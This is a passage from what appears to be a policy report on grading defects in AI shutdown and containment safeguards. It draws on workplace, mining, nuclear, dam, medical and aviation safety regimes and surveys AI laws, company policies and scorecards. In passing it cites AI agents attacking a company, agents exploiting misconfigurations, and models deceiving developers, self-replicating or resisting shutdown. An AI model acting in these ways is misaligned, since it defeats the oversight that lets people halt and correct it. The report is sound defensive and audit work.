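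OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* turns the court decisions into four steps for deciding whether a violation is serious. The inspector determines, in order, what type of accident the broken rule is meant to prevent, the worst injury that could reasonably be expected from it, whether that injury counts as death or serious physical harm, and whether the employer knew or should have known of the hazard. The likelihood of the accident doesn't affect any of these steps, although the inspector can't cite a hazard without evidence that employees are or could be exposed to it. An unguarded edge 30 feet up is serious if employees work beside it, however unlikely they are to fall. Unless it contains broken glass, debris on the floor usually isn't serious, because tripping mostly causes bruises.

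When OSHA rates any kind of violation, it presumes that the accident happens, so its inspectors never have to decide whether a piece of equipment is "emergency" equipment, as mining judges do. The label "serious" still distinguishes some violations from others, because many accidents do little harm. It would distinguish much less among defects in emergency-only safeguards. Nearly any fire that makes people run for an exit could kill someone, so nearly any defect in the exit would be serious.

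To call a health hazard such as chemical exposure serious, the inspector has to record how often and for how long workers breathe the chemical in. Although this resembles a measure of likelihood, it mostly measures harm, because the dose determines the illness. It is little help in predicting whether an accident will happen.

### What likelihood does to the fine

OSHA considers the likelihood of an injury when it sets the fine. Under the penalty chapter of its *Field Operations Manual*, the inspector rates the probability as "greater" or "lesser" and combines it with the severity of the injury. The table shows the fines for serious violations from OSHA (2026), before any reductions. The last column is calculated from these amounts.

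| Severity of injury | Greater probability | Lesser probability | Discount for lesser probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (death, permanent disability) | $16,550 | $11,823 | 29% |
| Medium (hospital stay) | $14,187 | $9,457 | 33% |
| Low (minor treatment) | $11,823 | $7,093 | 40% |

OSHA adds severity and probability instead of multiplying them. A "lesser" probability takes about $4,730 off the fine whatever the injury, so the percentage discount is smallest for the deadliest hazards. Weighting by base rate would reduce the fine much more. If two accidents would both be fatal and differ only in likelihood, one that is a hundred times less likely has 99% less expected harm, but its fine is at most 29% lower. The presumption therefore still largely applies when OSHA sets the penalty.

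Oddly, under the additive scale, a fault that could in rare cases kill someone costs the same $11,823 as one that often causes injuries needing only minor treatment.

A "lesser" probability rating also affects fines in ways the table doesn't show. OSHA can take up to 25% off a fine for an employer's good-faith safety efforts, but not if the violation is both high-severity and of greater probability. For a large employer with no other adjustments, the full reduction would lower the fine for the rarer deadly hazard to about $8,870, which is 46% below the fine for the more likely one. A violation in the top category, which a rare hazard never reaches, can also raise the employer's fines by 20% for the next five years.

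OSHA sets no numerical threshold between greater and lesser probability of injury. Inspectors consider how many workers are exposed, how often, how close they are to the hazard and whether it has hurt anyone before. Exposure for four hours a day, five days a week, may count as greater, and a non-routine task done once or twice a year may count as lesser. These factors, like the mining points formula, are hard to apply to a locked fire exit. Staff work behind the locked door all day, which suggests a greater probability, but they may never need to go through it, which suggests a lesser one.

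An OSHA area director can override the probability assessment if it makes the result unreasonably high or low, and can propose the top fine instead of a moderate one as a deterrent. The director must explain either decision in the case file. An AI auditor could use a similar override for a shutdown path with a very uncertain demand rate, as long as the auditor records the reason in the audit file.

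If we treat the £1 billion loss in the earlier grid example as high severity, the penalty for the dead shutdown path would start at $11,823 on OSHA's scale. The filter that blocks harmless requests would not count as serious, however often it blocked them. This reverses the risk grid's order.

### Dams and the people below them

American dam regulators leave likelihood out of a dam's hazard class. They assign each dam to one of three classes by assuming that it fails or that someone operates it wrongly. *Hazard Potential*, from Hawaii's Department of Land and Natural Resources, defines a dam as "high" if its failure would probably kill at least one person, "significant" if no deaths are likely but the failure would do real economic or environmental damage, and "low" if the damage would be small and mostly on the owner's land.

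A dam's hazard class does not depend on its condition or on how likely it is to fail. A new dam and a crumbling one above the same town would both be rated "high". According to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks*, the United States had about 16,745 high-hazard dams in 2025, but that figure alone does not show how many are in bad repair.

The federal definition counts only the harm that the failure adds. Suppose a storm would flood 30 houses with the dam intact and 40 if it broke. The dam's class would depend on the harm at the ten additional houses. This difference is the L − L₀ in the formula for a defect's added harm, and it is useful for AI findings too. If, even with a working shutdown path, an agent would have deleted half the customer files before anyone could react, the auditor should count only the other half against the defect.

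A regulator can still consider likelihood later, when it decides how to use a dam's class. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, says the federal guidelines do not set design criteria or inspection priorities, and leave both to the authority responsible for the dam. Hawaii uses the classes to prioritise its safety work and to identify dams that must meet extra requirements. A regulator that wants to start repairs with the worst dams needs a separate assessment of their condition, which the national inventory of dams includes.

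A dam's class can change even if the dam itself doesn't, for example when a developer builds houses downstream. A shutdown path could move up a class in the same way if the company connected it to a more capable model or to ten times as many copies. But repairing a safeguard doesn't change its class, so the class cannot serve as a severity rating for a finding. It is better for deciding in advance which safeguards an auditor should inspect often.

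### One nuclear agency, two answers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts inspection findings at power plants into four colours. The operator handles the response to a Green finding, White and Yellow findings bring progressively more regulatory attention, and a Red finding means unacceptable performance. The NRC uses different procedures for different safeguards, and two of them treat the likelihood that a safeguard will be needed in opposite ways.

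The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) is used to rate defects in emergency plans, which set out how a plant would recognise a radiological emergency, warn the authorities and advise them on protecting the public. The probability of the accident has "no relevance" to the rating, and the agency informally describes it as 1.0. The inspector asks what the defect would probably have done in an emergency, or would do in a future one if nobody fixed it first.

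The NRC's rating depends on whether a defect leaves a function lost or only degraded. Suppose a plant can declare an emergency over a radioactive release using either a monitor reading or a laboratory sample, and the monitor's threshold is wrong. Staff could still declare the emergency from the sample, but later than they should, so NRC inspectors may treat the function as degraded. The finding may be White if poor staffing or facilities degrade one of the most important functions, such as recommending an evacuation, and Yellow if that function is lost. In this report's notation, the NRC grades q and L but not d.

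NRC inspectors also give credit for backups, as long as the plant had them before its operators discovered the problem or should have discovered it. Mining law gives no credit for redundant safety measures. An inspector using the NRC's approach at the Cumberland Mine could have asked whether miners would have got out by following the conveyor belt, and might have called the escape route degraded instead of lost. The NRC's approach seems better because a backup that would still work during the emergency lowers the expected harm.

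Whether a nuclear plant is running during an inspection doesn't affect the severity rating of a fault in its emergency preparedness. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives the example of a plant that is shut down when an inspector finds a faulty trigger for declaring an emergency at full power. The fault gets the same rating as if the reactor were running. By that logic, a company could not reduce the severity rating of a broken shutdown path by pointing out that its agents were idle when the fault was found.

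The NRC's better argument for ignoring an accident's probability when rating defects in an emergency plan is that emergency planning is the last line of defence, and exists partly because the design might be flawed or the operators might make mistakes. A calculation that an accident is very unlikely assumes that the design and the operators will perform roughly as expected. If the plan is there in case that calculation is wrong, the NRC would undermine the plan by using the calculation to excuse its defects. The NRC also argues that probability is irrelevant because improbable accidents may have worse consequences than probable ones, but that is just as good a reason to multiply probability by consequences.

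Even so, the NRC does not fully apply the presumption that the emergency will happen. It generally rates a failure during a real emergency as more severe than a defect found in a routine inspection, which has "only a prospective impact". If the inspector treated the emergency as certain, the same lost function should get the same rating in both cases. A real emergency may provide better evidence of what went wrong and may have hurt people, but the NRC also seems to rate the inspection defect lower partly because no emergency has happened.

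The NRC makes another exception for drills. If staff perform badly in an exercise and the operator notices and corrects the problem, the agency does not treat the poor performance as a finding. It can issue a finding if the operator misses the problem or does not correct it in time. The agency worries that penalising operators for weaknesses they report would make them report fewer. AI companies would have a similar incentive to run easy shutdown drills if an auditor turned every failed drill into a severe finding. The exception covers only people's performance, so a wrong procedure exposed by a drill is still a finding.

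The second procedure, Appendix H of the same inspection manual chapter, covers the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor meant to hold in radioactive material after the core melts. Like the evacuation plan, containment is clearly an emergency-only safeguard. But the inspector rates a defect by how much it raises the yearly frequency of a "large early release", one big enough and fast enough to kill people nearby before they can leave. An increase of less than 1 in 10 million a year is Green, from there to 1 in a million is White, up to 1 in 100,000 is Yellow, and anything higher is Red.

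The table applies these thresholds to an open hole in the containment building at two imaginary plants. At plant A the core is expected to melt once in 200,000 years, and at plant B once in 20,000 years. We assume that a melted core would cause a large early release if and only if the hole were open.

| How long the hole was open | Plant A: added frequency per year | Plant A rating | Plant B: added frequency per year | Plant B rating |
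|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.00000004 | Green | 0.0000004 | White |
| 30 days | 0.0000004 | White | 0.000004 | Yellow |
| 1 year | 0.000005 | Yellow | 0.00005 | Red |

The hole is the same in all six cases. The rating rises one colour if the accident is ten times as likely or the hole stays open about ten times as long. Under the emergency-planning procedure, a lost evacuation function would get the same colour at both plants.

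The NRC's stated reason does not explain why the two procedures differ. In both of its emergency-planning documents, the agency lists containment among the protections it requires out of prudence, not because of accident probabilities. If prudence is a reason to ignore probability when rating the evacuation plan, it should also be a reason to ignore it when rating the containment building.

A more practical explanation is that the frequency of a large release is a workable measure for containment defects but not for emergency-planning defects. Engineers can model how a hole in the containment building changes that frequency. A broken siren neither melts the core nor opens the building, so it would barely change the frequency, and practically every emergency-planning defect would be rated Green. The D.C. Circuit had a similar worry about lifelines. An analyst could in principle extend the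 model to count deaths caused by a slow evacuation, but the NRC's release-frequency thresholds would not be suitable for rating that count.

### Medical devices, aircraft and software flaws

Under the international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, as amended in 2015, manufacturers assume a 100% probability that the software fails, because engineers have no agreed statistical method for estimating it. The software's class then depends mainly on whether a failure would pose no unacceptable risk, could cause minor injury, or could cause serious injury or death. Higher classes require more rigorous development and testing. The manufacturer may take account of protection outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on a pump, and may estimate the likelihood of the other events needed for a patient to be hurt. The manufacturer of an emergency alarm would therefore assume that the alarm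 fails but could still consider how often a patient needs it, whereas mining law presumes that the emergency happens.

Aircraft designers must limit both the overall chance of disaster and the chance of disaster once a backup has failed. Under the US rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration added requirements for disasters caused by two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding more fault tolerance would be impractical. The chance that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. If it is present, the disaster must still be "remote", or no more likely than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. For example, if a backup is broken without anyone knowing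 1 time in 100,000 and the main system fails once in 10,000 hours, the combined probability meets the one-in-a-billion limit. But the design still fails because the chance of disaster while the backup is broken is 1 in 10,000 per hour, about ten times the limit for a remote event.

Software security teams score severity and likelihood separately. The CVSS base score measures severity. In version 4.0, if the person scoring the flaw enters nothing about current threats, the calculation assumes the worst case, in which attackers are already exploiting it. FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System measures likelihood by estimating the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. A team can use both scores to decide what to repair first. However, the base score still partly reflects likelihood. A flaw that anyone on the internet can reach scores higher than one that requires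 physical access to the machine, partly because more people could try to exploit it.

### How far the pattern holds

The most common approach is to classify a fault by presuming that the harmful event occurs, then use likelihood to set the penalty or the order of repairs. OSHA does this most clearly, and software security teams do much the same with two scores. Mining law does it less clearly because its penalty formula doesn't specify which event the inspector should rate. Each dam regulator can decide whether to use likelihood in the second step.

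Nuclear regulation doesn't follow this arrangement. For emergency plans, likelihood is left out of the second step too, because the agency's response depends on the colour. For containment buildings, the colour already takes likelihood into account. The aircraft rule doesn't have two steps, because the designer must pass every test before the aircraft can fly.

The regimes also differ in what they presume. OSHA and the mining courts presume the event that makes the safeguard necessary, while the medical and aircraft rules presume that the safeguard itself has failed. Presuming failure is useful to a designer who doesn't know whether a backup works, but it adds nothing for an auditor who has just found that a shutdown path doesn't work, since q is already 1 and the open question is how much weight to give d. The workplace, mining and nuclear schemes are the closer precedents for that question.

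Safety regimes differ partly because only some have a usable estimate of likelihood. Regulators include likelihood in the main rating for containment buildings and aircraft, where engineers have models and failure records, while the medical standard presumes failure because no agreed estimate exists. But some raters leave likelihood out even when they could estimate it. The inspector at the Cumberland Mine could judge that a fire was unlikely, and the NRC has frequency estimates for reactor accidents, but neither is used in the rating. In these two cases, likelihood is left out because of what the safeguard is for, so a better estimate of d, the likelihood of an emergency, would not change the rule.

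| Regime | What the rater presumes | Where likelihood enters | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine emergency equipment | The emergency | The penalty points, though the formula leaves the event unclear | Otherwise almost no defect in emergency equipment could be S&S |
| Workplace safety | An accident | The fine, as "greater" or "lesser" probability | Employers should not guess at the odds before obeying a rule |
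| Dams | Failure or wrong operation | Later decisions by each regulator, if at all | A simple system that the public can understand and agencies can apply uniformly |
| Nuclear emergency plans | A radiological emergency | Nowhere explicitly, although failures in real emergencies rate higher | Planning is a prudent last line of defence |
| Nuclear containment buildings | Neither the accident nor the release | The rating itself | The rating should reflect the added risk of a release |
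| Medical software | Failure of the software | Estimates for the other events that lead to harm | Engineers have no agreed way to estimate software failure |
| Aircraft | One hidden failure, as an extra test | The same test, as limits on both failures | Aircraft should not fly one likely failure away from disaster |
| Software vulnerabilities | Active exploitation, unless the scorer enters threat data | A separate estimate of exploitation | Severity and risk are different things |

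## What AI laws, standards and scorecards ask of shutdown and containment

An auditor who finds that an AI company can't stop its agents will often have no rule to cite, unlike a mine inspector who finds a lifeline out of reach. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws, technical standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement about stopping in only seven. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, counted a provision if it let a public authority order a halt, or if it required a company to carry one out or to build in the ability to halt.

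### Seven binding laws out of forty

The table follows Perez's account of the seven laws.

| Law | Who can or must stop what | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Human overseers can halt a high-risk system; a company using one must suspend its own use | The system presents a risk (for the duty to suspend) |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
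| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a violation | An investigation finds that the company broke its safety duties |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system; agencies can require the same | A serious incident |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | Providers must stop illegal content; regulators can suspend a service | Illegal content appears, and for suspension the provider refuses to correct it or the case is serious |
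| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service; regulators can order the same | A major security threat, or a refusal to make corrections |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has removed the system's ability to label AI content |

None of these provisions rates the severity of a stop mechanism that doesn't work, or directs the assessor to assume that the emergency has happened. Most apply only after some event. Under the Vietnamese law, a company with no way to suspend its system would seem to break the rule only if a serious incident occurred and the company failed to act. The mining commission thought a similar gap absurd in the lifeline case.

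Only the EU AI Act clearly requires companies to build a stop function before anyone needs it. South Korea's older law comes close. It lets a minister recommend that companies adopt an emergency shutdown function, but companies do not have to comply.

The seven also differ in what they can stop. The EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law apply to a system that is running. The others mostly cut off a service or a particular use. In California, for instance, when a provider revokes one customer's licence, the system keeps running for everyone else.

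### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and in running critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", which must stop it in a safe state. The Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. A general coding agent may fall outside this category, so an auditor has to establish what the system does before citing the article.

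The duty falls on the provider, roughly the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The provider must supply a system that its customers' staff can stop, assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation, and describe them in the instructions. These duties all concern design. If a provider delivers a working stop command and the customer lets the night engineer's permission to use it lapse, the provider has probably complied with Article 14, even though nobody can stop the system at night. The customer, or "deployer", has a separate duty to suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

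The Act has no scale for rating the severity of a broken stop button. If a system breaks the rules, the national authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of no more than fifteen working days. The Act's general definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A company could plausibly use that definition to argue that the defect is less serious because an emergency is unlikely, although Article 14 itself makes no allowance for that.

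The required response to missing technical documentation is more definite. If the company doesn't supply it, the authority must restrict, prohibit or recall the system, even if its stop button works.

Perez points out that no public authority can use the stop button or order anyone to press it. Companies decide whether the situation calls for a stop. The Act mainly governs whom they must tell, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. A provider must report a serious incident within fifteen days, or within ten if someone has died, and within two in a few kinds of case.

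The duty can also move to a company that can't carry it out. If a second company relabels a high-risk system or modifies it substantially, that company becomes the system's provider. The original developer may still run the underlying model, but it owes the second company only information, technical access and similar help. An auditor who finds a defect should record which company has the legal duty and which one can stop the system.

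### The code for general-purpose models

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and most agents. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers can show that they meet their obligations by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under Measure 4.2 of its safety chapter, a signatory must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if the signatory itself judges the model's systemic risks unacceptable. An appendix lists loss of control as one of these risks and describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

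With the lifelines, the outcome depended on whether the hazard was the fire or the delayed escape. The code's wording favours a severe rating for a broken shutdown path, because the risk it lists is losing the ability to shut a model down, not the misbehaviour that would make someone want to. The appendix gives misalignment, self-replication and resistance as ways people might lose control, so a company could argue that an engineer's lapsed permission is a different, ordinary kind of fault. It could also concede that the risk is listed but judge it acceptable because it doesn't expect to need the path. Measure 4.2 leaves that judgement to the company, so it allows base-rate weighting but doesn't require it.

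### American laws that require reports

Perez found no American law on AI that provides a way to stop a running system. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents but does not require them to maintain a shutdown path. One kind of incident is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A shutdown path that had stopped working without anyone noticing would not be an incident of this kind. New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording and takes effect in January 2027. Perez's forty instruments did not include Illinois's SB 315, so an auditor in Illinois needs to check it separately.

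SB 53 might still apply indirectly to a shutdown procedure that doesn't work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including from models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. So if a framework promised a tested shutdown procedure, an auditor could report a broken one as a possible violation. But it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and a developer can avoid violations by promising very little.

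In June 2026, US export controls forced an AI product offline. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It then trained a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order, and restored the models in stages, finishing on 1 July.

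The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill in Congress, would require developers above a size threshold to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined type of incident, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its activity records. Because developers would have to maintain these abilities at all times, an auditor could cite a defect before any incident. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor, and in early October it was still with a House subcommittee.

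California tried something similar in SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model in training, the finished model and every derivative under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The second requirement concerns L₀, the harm done even when the safeguard works. That harm could be large if, for example, a hospital's systems depend on the model.

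### Voluntary American standards

Item MANAGE 2.4 of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) states that mechanisms for overriding, disengaging or deactivating an AI system should be "in place and applied". The word "applied" helps auditors because it rules out a shutdown path that exists only in a procedure document. The item doesn't indicate how serious it is to fall short.

On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other American agencies, the NSA and CISA, published a more detailed list of ten voluntary practices. The practices are meant mainly for organisations that train and test very capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) says they call for ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, along with drills and independent external auditors. Developers should also design their controls assuming that agents will "frequently locate and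 exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

This comes closest among the American standards to an emergency presumption, but it differs in one respect. A mining judge assumes a fire however unlikely it is, while the three agencies estimate a high demand rate because they expect agents to find gaps often. The two approaches would still give similar ratings to a gap in containment, since an auditor who used base-rate weighting and accepted the agencies' expectation would hardly discount it. The expectation is less helpful for rating a shutdown path, because an agent may find a gap in its network rules without anyone needing to halt the whole service. The agencies' advice is also about designing controls, so an auditor would have to extend it to grading findings.

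The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says developers should have policies for shutting agents down after unintended activity, and also when controls fail or monitors go down. Before restarting agents, developers should check that the shutdown mechanisms, network limits and other layers of containment work.

The restart check implies a severe rating for a broken shutdown path. If developers follow the check, agents stay off until someone repairs the path, however unlikely it is to be needed again. But the check applies only before a restart. For starting or resuming work more generally, senior leaders must be satisfied with the level of risk, and they could decide that the emergency is too unlikely to justify delaying a training run. A strict auditor would argue that if the path is too defective for a restart, agents that are already running should be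 stopped too.

The practices also mention severity scoring, apparently for incidents rather than defects in safeguards. They define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An auditor might try to classify an unused gap in containment as a near-miss because it makes an incident foreseeable, which is a much easier test to meet than "likely". But a permission that has lapsed without anyone noticing is harder to describe as an event.

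The word "uninstructed" creates another limit. If an attacker tricks an agent into leaving its environment, the agent counts as instructed, so its escape is not primarily a control incident. The company would need its shutdown path just as much, but a log of control incidents would not show this.

Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. It recommends external auditors but contains nothing about halting an AI system, so companies could satisfy it by hiring auditors who have no agreed standard for shutdown.

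### One button and six places to stop

A requirement for a stop button does not specify which part of an agent the button should stop. An agent typically consists of a model that decides what to do and a separate program that carries out those decisions through tools such as email or a database. The two often run on different companies' servers. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt the agent.

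| Where to stop | Limits of stopping there | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Other software may still carry out earlier instructions | Model provider |
| The connections to tools | The program may retry or find another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program can start again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud company |
| The model's servers | The program keeps running, with some actions already under way | Model provider |
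| The processors | Export controls cover buying chips, not using them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | A power cut may corrupt the records needed to investigate | Electricity company or data centre |

A stop in any of these places does not undo emails already sent, payments already made or records already changed. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, coordinating through a shared store of software components. Such a channel is another place to intervene, but none of the forty instruments covers one.

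Perez found no instrument that provides for stopping an agent in several places at once or sets the order in which to do it. Article 14 of the EU Act requires a halt in a "safe state" but does not define one. This makes it hard to decide whether a shutdown path is defective. Suppose a company's button stops the model from answering, but the agent's program keeps deleting a queue of files. The company and an auditor could disagree about whether the button works, and Article 14 gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

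The number of places also affects q, the chance of failure on demand. If a complete stop requires four actions and each fails independently one time in twenty (an invented figure), at least one will fail about 19% of the time. An auditor who tested only one of the four would estimate q at 5%.

Perez also criticises the seven laws for not fully specifying either what a company must preserve when it stops a system or when it may restart it. The NIST practices, published twelve days after the latest version of his survey, partly cover both points. Under them, developers should keep as much of the model and its environment as an investigation needs, and should make the checks described above before restarting. But the practices are voluntary, so an auditor can recommend them but can't hold a company to them unless it has adopted them.

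### What developers' own policies promise

An auditor can always check a company against its own published policy. Perez reviewed four such policies and found that none required the company to build the ability to interrupt a running system.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of its three scenarios about competitors, but it does not address a model that is already running. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halt further development if a model reaches its "Critical" capability level, until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards. The framework relies on isolated environments and restricted permissions to contain a misaligned model. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet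 stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. Containment allowed OpenAI to continue that work, so a flaw in the containment would have removed much of the justification for continuing.

When Google DeepMind assesses how much risk remains under its Frontier Safety Framework, it considers "the likelihood and consequences of our mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". This is closer to base-rate weighting than to an emergency presumption, because it counts likelihood. However, it combines the chance that someone tests the safeguard (d) with the chance that it then fails (q). It also concerns safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and the company's only response to an unacceptable result is to withhold a model that it hasn't yet released.

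Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, a general policy from 2022, is the most useful of the four for an auditor. Developers must describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each change takes to reach every endpoint. An auditor could compare the stated time with a measured one. However, these requirements cover only the description of a shutdown and assume that the company can carry it out.

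### Scorecards of policies and published evidence

Several organisations grade AI developers on safety. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Containment falls under risk treatment, where the median was 21%. It is defined more narrowly here, as information security that prevents outsiders from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out. For risks of losing control, most developers described possible research rather than existing safeguards.

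Stelling and colleagues base these scores on the text of each framework, and they acknowledge that written commitments may not match what companies do. A company with an excellent but unpublished shutdown procedure could therefore score close to zero. The scores also reflect whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company could score well even if its shutdown procedure no longer works.

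Their scoring is based on a model of risk management that treats likelihood differently from both the emergency presumption and base-rate weighting. A developer first decides how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then sets pairs of thresholds, the first for what the model can do and the second for how well a safeguard must then work. In an invented example, if a model can break into well-defended networks unaided, the shutdown path must work in 99 of 100 drills. A developer that can't meet the second threshold should pause. Likelihood affects where the developer sets the thresholds, but once they are set, a broken shutdown path fails the test however rarely anyone expects to need it.

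That would give an auditor a clear way to rate a finding without arguing about odds each time. Few auditors could use it yet, because all twelve developers scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Seven of them also scored zero for involving internal auditors, who are best placed to discover that a safeguard has failed.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies from A+ to F. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Shutdown and containment fit best under "internal monitoring and control interventions", one of four indicators in the existential safety area. The experts graded each area as a whole, not its individual indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade for existential safety, a D+, Google DeepMind got a D,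 and the other six companies got an F.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) shows the kind of evidence experts received for an earlier edition. Several entries read "No public control plan found". One company said in its survey response that it had emergency control measures, but it had published no formal plan. These entries cover plans and companies' own accounts, and a company's statement that it can contain an incident doesn't show that the mechanism works.

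The index is sometimes more specific about authority. The Future of Life Institute notes that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt deployment independently of the company's executives. An outsider can spot this gap in the human part of a shutdown path without testing anything, but a purely technical fault would be much harder to see. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the index on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, so the grades don't reflect how OpenAI's containment performed in July.

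An average is a poor way to grade an emergency-only safeguard. If the index's six areas counted equally, and so did the four indicators in existential safety, internal monitoring and control would make up about 4% of a company's overall grade. Dropping from an A to an F on that indicator would lower the overall grade by 0.17 of a grade point, less than the difference between a C+ and a C. The experts choose their own weights, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. The average is useful for comparing companies across many practices, but a board that read only the overall grade could miss a shutdown path that doesn't work, much as it could with the risk grid.

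Guidelight AI Standards, which studies safety practices at leading AI developers, looks more directly at shutdown. It found that few leading developers have published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*. This again measures published plans, but an auditor can at least learn from a published plan who is supposed to act and what is supposed to happen, and then check whether either is true.

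These scorecards don't grade individual defects, so none of them presumes an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* includes a warning scale that runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms. The scale seems to track how far a loss of control has progressed, so a broken shutdown path might not register on it while agents behave normally. An auditor who mistook it for a severity scale would give the lowest rating to the defects that only an emergency would expose.

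### How sure the auditor is

An auditor's confidence in a finding is separate from the finding's severity. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express that confidence. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the highest that AI audits currently achieve, as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is level 2, which involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

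For a shutdown path, a level 1 audit might involve reading the procedure and interviewing the engineers, and a level 2 audit might also involve checking the list of who currently has permission to issue the command. Brundage and colleagues don't give this example. A level 1 audit could easily miss a lapsed permission that a level 2 audit would find, so a clean result at level 1 is weaker evidence that q is low.

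The severity and assurance scales are easy to confuse in a report. If an auditor suspects from interviews that a shutdown path doesn't work but can't confirm it, lowering the severity rating would mix doubt about the evidence with a judgement about harm. It would be clearer to rate the finding as severe and state that the assurance is low, so that the company knows to check the path urgently.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. For a shutdown path, the assumptions might include how many copies of an agent are running, which cloud accounts they use and which model they run on. If a company passed its audit in March and moved half its agents to a new cloud account in April, the conclusion about its shutdown path would no longer be valid until someone examined the path again.

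## Testing whether the safeguard would work when called on

Even if an auditor assumes the emergency will happen, the rating depends on q, the chance that the safeguard fails when someone needs it. The evidence for q is often unclear. For example, a shutdown path may have worked in last year's drill, or the company may have a procedure that nobody has tried at night.

Before testing the safeguard, the auditor has to define what counts as working, and the definition needs a time limit. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control inside a company as being unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt what AI systems do to its code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each delete two customer files a minute. The company loses 20,000 files if stopping them takes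 ten minutes and 120,000 if it takes an hour, but the log would record a successful shutdown in both cases.

### Seven links in a shutdown path

| Link | Question for the company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Would anyone notice, wherever the agents run? | Planted misbehaviour; a list of work that the monitors don't cover |
| Verification | Can staff tell a real alarm from a false one in time? | Timed drills that mix real and false alarms |
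| Authority | Who can order a stop at 3 a.m., and do they know it? | Named people and deputies; records of past decisions |
| Command | Does the command work for the person on duty? | A live test with that person's own permissions |
| Reach | Does it stop every copy and cut off its credentials? | A list of copies and accounts, checked against cloud bills |
| Confirmation | How does the company know that everything has stopped? | Network traffic and processor use, measured separately from the shutdown tool |
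| Restart | Who decides that it is safe to start again? | Written conditions; proof that someone fixed the cause |

A failure in any of the first five links can leave agents running, and poor confirmation can make a partial stop look complete. A bad restart can cause another emergency, though it doesn't raise q for the one that has just ended.

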